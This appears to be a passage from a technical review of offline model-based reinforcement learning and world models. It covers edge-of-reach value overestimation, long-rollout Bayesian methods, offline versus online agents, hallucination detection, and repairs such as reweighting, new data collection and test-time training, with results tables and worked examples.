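Offline model-based methods can fail even when the model has no errors. When *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the real dynamics, the usual methods failed on most of the paper's tests.

Sims and colleagues blame the short rollouts that these methods use to limit compounding errors. Suppose a log covers cells 0 to 10 on a line, and each rollout starts in a logged cell and makes at most five one-cell moves. The agent can reach cell 15, but only on the last move of a rollout. No rollout continues from cell 15, so training never corrects that cell's value, even though the value of cell 14 depends on it. If the network's estimate for cell 15 is 50 and the true value is 0, a backup gives cell 14 a value of 49.5, and after five backups cell 10 has a value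 of 47.5. The policy then moves the agent toward cell 15. They call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier.

This resembles the extrapolation error in ordinary Q-learning, except that the untested part is a state instead of an action. It can occur even with a perfect model, where every uncertainty penalty is zero. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method that uses such a penalty, with RAVL, which Sims and colleagues proposed to fix the problem. RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target.

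| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, real dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, real dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Two further results support the explanation. In a simple two-dimensional task with perfect dynamics, values exploded with 10-step rollouts. Correcting only the values of edge-of-reach states, which made up just 0.4 percent of the states in training, solved the problem. On a Walker2d log with a learned model, the estimated values grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million per step could have justified them, while the model's rewards stayed below 10.

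Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties work on these benchmarks mainly by accident, because the model tends to be most uncertain in the distant regions where edge-of-reach states lie. That conclusion is convincing for D4RL, where learned models are very accurate, but Sims and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for tasks that are harder to model. The experiment also provides little evidence about COMBO, whose penalty doesn't depend on model uncertainty and so wouldn't vanish with a perfect model.

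### Long rollouts without pessimism

If short rollouts cause the overestimation, longer ones should reduce it. A target built from k predicted rewards weights the estimated value at the end by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 95 percent after 5 steps, 53 percent after 64 and 0.6 percent after 512. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect in NEUBAY, an algorithm with no penalty for uncertainty.

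NEUBAY trains 100 world models on the same log and treats them as a sample from the posterior, the probability distribution over environments plausible given the data. Each rollout uses one of these models from start to finish. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from recent results which kind of environment it is in and adapt. NEUBAY trains the policy to maximize average return across the models, whereas a pessimistic method optimizes for the worst plausible ones.

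Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot-machine arms. The log covers only the first, which pays 1 on half of its pulls. A learner with a large enough penalty always plays that arm and earns about 50 in 100 pulls. Another learner tries the second arm ten times and then keeps to whichever arm is better. It earns about 80 if the second arm pays 80 percent of the time, and about 47 if the second arm pays 20 percent of the time, so it loses only about 3 by trying the worse arm. This advantage depends on the learner being able to survive a bad trial.

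Errors compound over long rollouts, so NEUBAY stops a rollout when the predictions of its 100 world models differ more than they do anywhere in the log. It adds no penalty for stopping. It also uses layer normalization in the models, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without normalization, predictions for HalfCheetah began to diverge after about ten steps. With both measures, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes.

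Stopping rollouts sooner sharply lowered the average score on 12 D4RL locomotion logs. The score was 80.1 with the standard threshold, 45.1 when rollouts stopped at the 99th percentile of disagreement in the log, and 22.5 when they stopped at the 90th. The estimated values in the failed runs were far too high, as Sims and colleagues' account predicts.

### Where pessimistic methods still do better

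Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It achieved the best average score yet on 7 of them, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. But leading pessimistic methods had higher averages on all four groups of tasks. For the two hardest groups, the table shows the best pessimistic method that uses a world model.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Leading pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
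| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robotic hand, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Coverage explains much of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. A narrow log is consistent with many environments, and 100 networks trained on it may not represent those environments well.

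Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a fairer comparison because nothing else changes. On the Hopper medium log, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across the 12 locomotion logs, a small penalty made almost no difference to the average score, and the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. In AntMaze, NEUBAY succeeded at least once on four mazes, and even the smallest penalty cut its average on those from 43.2 to 5.0, so pessimism can't be the whole reason other methods do better in AntMaze.

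Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real simulator, and they say competing methods do the same. Someone with only logged data couldn't choose settings this way. They suggest adding penalties in safety-critical uses, where the harm from one bad trial can outweigh the gains from many good ones.

### What online agents correct

An online agent can correct a model that its policy exploits, because the policy visits the states the model overrates. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi et al., 2025) measured what an offline agent loses without this feedback. It tested DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on rollouts in a learned world model, on 31 tasks, including simulated robot control and simple video games.

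The study compared three agents. The active agent gathered its own data. The passive agent trained on the active agent's complete log from the start. The tandem agent received the same training batches as the active agent, in the same order, but started with different random weights. The tandem comparison resembles the earlier side-by-side test of Q-learning agents but adds a world model.

The active agent generally did best, and in one maze task it was the only one to reach the goal. A typical place on its final path appeared 650 times in the log, compared with about 55 for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's. Once an offline agent reached an unfamiliar place, its model predicted badly, and its next actions often led somewhere just as unfamiliar. In *Space Invaders*, however, the passive agent learned faster because it had successful episodes from the beginning.

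Bad world models caused only part of the gap between the tandem and active agents. Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. This removed most of the gap on a hopping task, but a large gap remained on a task with a four-legged robot. A model that works well for one policy can still have errors that another policy exploits.

A little new experience restored most of the lost performance. Passive agents that gathered 10 percent of their data themselves, at regular intervals, recovered the active agent's performance. Chen and colleagues also tried gathering data only when needed. Every 5,000 steps, they compared the world model's error on the agent's own test episodes with its error on the log, and collected 2,000 new steps if the ratio exceeded 1.35. This worked about as well with an average of 5.67 percent new data. But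 the test episodes are also real interaction, so the method needs more of it than that figure suggests.

The choice of log mattered too. Passive agents trained only on the second half of the active agent's log, which had the most skillful behavior, did worse than those trained on all of it. Logs from agents that sought out unfamiliar states reduced the problem, but on hard tasks they contained too little useful behavior. Agents rewarded for both the task and exploration produced better logs for those tasks.

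If no new trials are possible, people may be able to spot a model's worst errors. In RENEW, a judge picks the more realistic of two imagined rollouts, and training makes that rollout more probable under the model. The judge compares realism because someone asked which rollout solves a maze better might choose one that goes through a wall. Most comparisons use rollouts that start where the predictions of an ensemble of models disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 of these comparisons raised the accuracy of predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, while random starting places gave 93.2 percent. The judge in these tests was a program that knew the correct moves, so people might be less reliable.

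### Imagined walking on a slippery floor

A world model can also miss a change in physical conditions. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) tested this with a DreamerV3 agent trained to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. They varied the floor's friction across 13 levels from 0.1 to 1.7. At each level, they gave the world model five real observations and let it imagine the next 64 steps.

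The trained policy's real reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1, as the robot lost its footing. To see whether the imagined motion also changed, Schäfer and colleagues measured how far each step departed from motion at constant velocity. Halving the friction increased this measure by about 16 percent in the real simulator but changed it by less than 1 percent in the imagined rollouts, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference remained when they used a policy trained across the full range of friction, so the robot's unfamiliarity with slippery floors doesn't explain it.

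Training on longer imagined rollouts didn't make up for the problem. A policy trained on 64-step rollouts got a reward of about 400, while the standard policy, trained on 15-step rollouts, got about 955. NEUBAY's results show that long rollouts can work, but NEUBAY stops them where its models' predictions disagree, and DreamerV3 doesn't. Schäfer and colleagues don't claim that the missing friction caused the lower reward, because long training runs of this kind can become unstable for other reasons.

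The test covered one robot and one family of world models, and measured only vertical position and speed. Its main weakness is that five observations cover less than one walking cycle, which may be too little to show how slippery the floor is. In that case, even an ideal model couldn't have adjusted its predictions. Schäfer and colleagues propose adding friction to the model's inputs, or giving it up to 64 steps of observations first. If the imagined walk still stayed the same, the model would be failing to use information in its inputs.

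## Testing a world model away from its data, and repairing it

Before a planner uses a world model, engineers usually measure the model's prediction error on held-out episodes. They may also check whether its videos look realistic. Neither check reveals much about how well the model will work for control. Held-out episodes from the same log contain the same patterns of behavior as the training episodes, so they rarely include the actions that would mislead a planner.

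An average error can also mislead because a planner depends on how the model ranks actions. Suppose two models predict how far each of ten pushes moves a block. The first overestimates every distance by 3 cm, while the second is exact for nine pushes and overestimates the tenth by 9 cm. The second model has the lower mean squared error, 8.1 cm² compared with 9 cm². But if the goal is to push the block as far as possible, a planner using the first model always picks the right push, and one using the second may wrongly pick the tenth.

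### Mild visual changes

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test platform that can change one property of a simulated scene at a time. The paper uses it to test LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM (another model that predicts latents) on Push-T, the block-pushing task from AnyGoal. The table gives the percentage of plans that succeeded.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
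|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Agent's color | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block's color | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Background color | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent's size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block's size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Agent's shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block's shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Changing the background color, which does not affect the physics, cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 50.8 to 6 percent. Even without changes, the three models scored well below the 94, 78 and 92 percent they reached in a standard test, so this test was evidently harder.

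Maes and colleagues also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans in four settings, each with 256 trajectories: training episodes, held-out expert episodes, episodes of random actions, and random episodes with every visual property changed. Errors rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so an engineer couldn't have used them to tell which plans would fail.

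They conclude that planning fails more because the inputs are unfamiliar than because the prediction error is large. Alternatively, the average error may hide the few mistakes that change how plans rank.

### Realistic video and useful video

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video generators by letting agents use the generated videos to choose between plans. In one task, the agent moves around to identify a partly hidden object. It succeeded 50.3 percent of the time without a video model and 58.3 percent with Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter generator that received the actions as text. Training Wan2.1 further on action-labeled recordings raised this to 62.6 percent. A generator about a tenth the size reached 61.0 percent after the same kind of training.

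The benefit was less consistent when a robot arm had to handle objects. The best video model raised one policy's success rate from 24.0 to 44.7 percent, but a stronger policy's only from 44.5 to 46.5 percent. *WorldArena* (2026) similarly found that commercial video generators made the best-looking videos but did little better on measures specific to robots.

A more direct test is to run policies inside a model and compare the outcomes with real trials. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between estimated and real success rates for ProWorld, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World.

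### Three kinds of hallucination

Such trials are expensive, so a warning signal from the model would be useful. Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for such a signal in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They use "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but doesn't match the real environment. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, with recordings of experts, random actions and human play. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests.

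They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- **Perceptual.** The model misrepresents the current image before predicting anything. For example, it may encode an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from training.
- **Action-marginalized.** The prediction hardly depends on the action.
- **Scene-diverging.** A longer rollout contains an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

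Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The first decodes a predicted latent into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the latent has changed. The model makes each prediction by removing noise in several steps, and the second signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later steps. The third repeats a prediction with different random noise and measures how much the results vary. They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, since fast scenes raise all three.

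On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality had an absolute value of about 0.80. Quality here means how much closer the generated frames are to the real ones than a copy of the last real frame would be. The next table shows how well the signals identify two kinds of failure across tasks, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Model ignores actions | Rollout no better than a frozen frame |
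|---|---|---|
| Change after re-encoding | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Shifts in later steps | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation with random noise | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The amount of motion in a scene predicts the second failure almost as well as the signals do. When little moves, a frozen frame is already an accurate prediction, and the signals are large because they are divided by motion. Part of the correlation of 0.80 may therefore reflect how still a scene is. The signals have a clearer advantage over motion in detecting models that ignore actions.

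### Balanced sampling and 50 new trajectories

Each training task has 260 episodes, but episode length varies across tasks from 25 to 1,000 steps. If training draws frames at random, a task with the longest episodes supplies 40 times as many frames as one with the shortest. Hansen and Wang instead drew equally from every task for another 30,000 training steps.

This improved rollout quality by an average of 0.88 decibels. The ratio that measures how much predictions worsen when actions are shuffled also rose by 0.29. The extra training alone probably doesn't explain this stronger response to actions, because the ratio rose by only 0.02 when sampling was balanced just for the image encoder and decoder and the prediction network got 30,000 more steps of ordinary training.

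They then adapted the model to the ten unfamiliar tasks with 50 new trajectories per task. In one method of collecting these trajectories, a planner searched for actions that the re-encoding signal marked as likely to cause hallucinations, and the agent carried them out. The table compares this method with other sources of data. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

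| New data | Image reconstruction (dB) | Rollout quality (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the warning signal | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Using the warning signal gave 57 percent of the improvement that expert data gave, without needing an expert. Data from an idle or random agent greatly improved reconstruction and rollout quality but made planning worse than adding no data. Checking only prediction quality would have missed this problem in both models.

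These planning scores come from only three episodes per task. The planner also starts its search from actions suggested by an imitation policy. If that policy also trained on the new data, expert recordings would have improved its suggestions and idle recordings would have made them worse, regardless of what the world model learned.

### A bound on the planner's regret

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) uses logged data to estimate whether to trust a model's decisions. Its method, CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore), is based on a bound on regret, the utility a planner loses by not taking the best action.

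Let μ(x, a) be the true average utility of action a in scene x, û(x, a) the model's prediction and δ = μ − û its error. Let π be the planner's policy and π* the policy that always takes the best action. Replacing μ with û + δ splits the regret into two parts:

regret = average of Σ (π* − π) û + average of Σ (π* − π) δ,

where each sum covers all actions. The first part is the predicted utility that the planner gives up by not following π*. It is negative if the model wrongly prefers the planner's choice to the best action.

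In the second part, an error that is equal for all actions cancels out, because the probabilities in each policy sum to 1. We can therefore replace δ with δ̄, the error minus its average over the actions in that scene. Multiplying and dividing by the behavior policy π_b then turns the second part into an average over the log:

average of Σ π_b · [(π* − π) / π_b] · δ̄.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. This gives

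regret ≤ ε · D + predicted utility given up,

where ε is the root-mean-square size of δ̄ in the log, and D is that of (π* − π) / π_b. D measures the mismatch in support, and it is large if the two policies differ on actions that are rare in the log.

Suppose a gentle push is worth 0.5 and a hard push 0.8, but the model predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The planner chooses the gentle push, so its regret is 0.3. The errors are −0.1 and 0.4, or −0.25 and 0.25 after subtracting their average, so ε is 0.25. If the gentle push makes up a share p of the log and the hard push a share q, D is √(1/p + 1/q).

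| Hard pushes in the log | D | ε · D | Predicted utility given up | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.83 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.51 | −0.20 | 2.31 |

The model makes the same errors in all three rows, but the guarantee weakens as hard pushes become rarer. At 1 percent, the guarantee is useless if utilities lie between 0 and 1.

Because π* is unknown in practice, CURE compares the planner with each fixed action. It subtracts ε · D for the pair from the planner's predicted advantage over that action, using estimates from the log and from validation clips. The model passes if the result is above −τ for every action, where τ is a small tolerance. Beating every fixed action is a weak test when the right push differs from scene to scene, so a second version checks individual decisions. However, it leaves out actions with too little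 support, any of which might have been better.

### Reweighting, more rollouts or new clips

CURE trains three versions of the model on the same log. One trains in the ordinary way, one gives all actions equal weight, and one gives more weight to the actions the planner chooses. If any version passes the test, CURE uses the one with the widest margin. If none passes, it looks for actions with too little support, collects new clips of them, retrains and tests again.

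For example, suppose a log has 10,000 clips of similar scenes with ten possible pushes. If all pushes counted equally, each would have a 10 percent share, so a push's weight is 10 percent divided by its actual share. If the largest allowed weight is 20, a push must make up at least 0.5 percent of the log, or 50 clips, to stay within that limit.

| Push | Share of log | Weight | Clips missing | Predicted utility |
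|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 5% | 2 | 0 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.2% | 50 | 30 | 0.64 |
| D | 0% | No limit | 50 | 0.30 |

If the model's error ε is 0.05, CURE treats any push whose prediction is within 2ε, or 0.10, of the best prediction as possibly the best push. That includes B and C. Since C has too little support, CURE collects more data first. If it can collect 40 clips, it divides them in proportion to how many each push is missing, so C gets 15 and D gets 25.

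Suppose the retrained model lowers C's predicted utility to 0.45. Then only A and B are close, and both have enough support, so CURE runs more rollouts of each. If the predicted utility varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging 16 rollouts gives a standard error of 0.05, and averaging 64 gives 0.025. More rollouts would not have corrected the original prediction for C, because they would all have come from the same poorly trained model.

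### How reweighting works

The weights come from ADIGen, a method from Kim, Zhu and colleagues' *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026). The ideal weight is ν/π_b, where ν is the desired probability of an action and π_b is its probability in the log. Estimating π_b and dividing by it is unstable when π_b is small, so ADIGen fits the weight α directly. For each action, it minimizes π_b α² − 2να, which is lowest at α = ν/π_b.

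ADIGen also trains a preliminary model of outcomes. It applies the weights only to the difference between the loss on real outcomes and the loss on outcomes from this preliminary model. The remaining bias depends on the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the preliminary model, so it is small if either is accurate.

Reweighting would help in the example of the agent that moves along a line and steps right 98 percent of the time. To make the model train as if both directions were equally common, each right step gets a weight of 0.51 and each left step a weight of 25. But 1,000 steps weighted this way would be only about as informative as 78 equally weighted ones, because the result depends mostly on about 20 left steps. Reweighting would not help if the log had no left steps.

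### Trusted and untrusted decisions

Kim and colleagues tested CURE on simulated kicks, a simulated robot arm, and Language-Table, in which a robot pushes blocks around a table. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. In simulated Language-Table, CURE marked 22 percent of decisions as trustworthy, and these had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Picking the same share by image accuracy selected worse decisions, with a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

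Realism was no better a guide when comparing whole models. The ordinary model's videos were more realistic than CURE's, with a Fréchet Video Distance of 22 compared with 80 (lower is better), but its regret was 3.1 times CURE's.

The next table gives the average regret over four tasks when 0.5, 5 or 25 percent of the logged clips departed from the usual action. CURE collected 300 new clips only at the 0.5 percent level.

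| Repair | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More rollouts only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New clips only | 0.44 | No new clips | No new clips |
| Pessimism with ten world models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Reweighting everywhere raised regret at the highest level, because large weights add noise even when there is little bias to remove. CURE avoids this by keeping the ordinary model when that model passes the test by a wider margin. Its advantage over pessimism is fairly small. Pessimism requires ten models but no rule for choosing repairs.

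The source of the new clips also affected the results. In simulated Language-Table at the lowest level, 300 clips chosen by CURE cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number of clips from the original behavior policy, or of the actions the model was most uncertain about, cut it to 0.38. Choosing actions uniformly cut it to 0.31, almost as good as CURE, because nearly every action lacked data.

In all these tests, the planner chose one action for the whole video, so the tests don't show whether CURE can detect errors that build up over a series of decisions.

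### The assumption of no hidden confounder

CURE assumes that the outcomes recorded for an action match what would happen if a planner chose it. The log of heavy and light blocks, in which every push moved its block 10 cm, breaks this assumption. A model that predicts 10 cm for every push has no error on validation clips from that log, and both kinds of push are common. CURE would therefore find no error and no lack of support, although the model is wrong about the effect of force.

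Reweighting doesn't help either, because every recorded movement is still 10 cm when the two kinds of push count equally. New trials in which the force doesn't depend on the weight would reveal the mistake, but CURE gives no reason to collect them if the model passes.

### Training after the environment changes

New data can also come from the planner's own actions during a task. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) updates a world model after each action the agent takes. It compares the predicted latent with the latent of the image that follows, takes one gradient step on the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and plans again. It restores the original model at the start of each episode.

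On Push-T with block shapes absent from training, this nearly doubled the success rate. It also helped with blurred, noisy and dark images. The gains were modest when the block or target turned red, probably because the model used color to tell them apart.

Restoring the model after every episode discards what it has learned about a lasting change, such as a waxed table. If each update removes 1 percent of the remaining error, 20 updates in one episode leave 82 percent of the original error. Keeping the updates across ten such episodes leaves 13 percent.

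*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) updates only the part of the model that predicts how actions change the latent, using a growing store of recent experience. The encoder and reward predictor stay fixed. The paper tests this method on eight changes in dynamics, such as rotating the direction in which each action moves the agent, across four simulated tasks.

After 500 episodes, prediction error in the latents had fallen by 83 percent on average. The best planning score rose from 0.267 without updates to 0.678. The average over all 500 episodes, 0.571, is a fairer measure, because 0.678 is the best of ten evaluations. In a separate comparison with the same number of updates, keeping the updates between episodes gave a best score of 0.729, compared with 0.289 for starting afresh each time.

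Like other online experience, these trials aren't influenced by an operator's hidden knowledge, and they reveal plans whose value the model overestimates. But the agent has to act on the faulty model first, which may be unacceptable if a single mistake is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tested only one lasting change at a time and didn't check whether the model still predicted the original dynamics accurately.

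### Matching the repair to the fault

| Repair | What it can fix | What it requires | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Training that neglects rare actions | Some examples of those actions | Missing actions, hidden confounders |
| More rollouts | Random variation in predicted utility | A model that is right on average | Bias |
| New clips | Missing states and actions | Real trials in the missing region | Features that the training loss leads the model to ignore |
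| Test-time training | Dynamics that differ from the log | Repeated real interaction after the change | Mistakes made before it adapts |

Adding rollouts had the clearest limit in Kim and colleagues' tests. In simulated Language-Table, raising the number of rollouts per action from one to 16 lowered regret from 0.17 to 0.12 when 5 percent of clips departed from the usual action. When only 0.5 percent did, regret stayed above 0.68. Comparing 128 candidate actions instead of 16 didn't help there either, with regret of 0.77 and 0.75 respectively.

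### Is hallucination a coverage problem?

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is "first and foremost, a data-coverage problem". Their maps of four tasks show more hallucination in rarely visited states, and adding data from unfamiliar tasks greatly improved predictions on those tasks. Kim and colleagues' results also support the claim when actions are nearly absent from the log, since only adding new clips helped much in that case.

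But Hansen and Wang trained only one model design with one main training method, so their study can't show that design and training matter less than coverage. The number of training frames for a task hardly predicted hallucination, but this isn't strong evidence against their claim about coverage, because thousands of nearly identical frames provide little coverage. Their balanced sampling is harder to classify because it improved the model without adding data, by changing how much each task counted in training.

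Other experiments varied the method while keeping the data fixed. Maes and colleagues trained five methods on the same expert recordings of Push-T, and success rates ranged from 12 to 94 percent. TD-MPC2 had the lowest rate, which poor coverage could explain, since its planner may have chosen actions outside the data. The other four methods still ranged from 75 to 94 percent on Push-T and from 62 to 86 percent on a cube-moving task. However, success rates don't measure hallucination directly.

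Taking negatives from the same episode corrected a model's representation without changing the videos or the network, which is stronger evidence that the training objective matters. In AnyGoal, models trained on the same log also differed greatly on movements through free space. The comparison of altered demonstrations with ordinary policy failures suggested that the kind of new data can matter as well as the amount.

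Coverage therefore limits what a model can learn about the effects of actions, but the objective and design affect how much of that it learns. To compare how much each contributes to hallucination, researchers would need to vary the data and the training method separately and measure the same failures in every combination.
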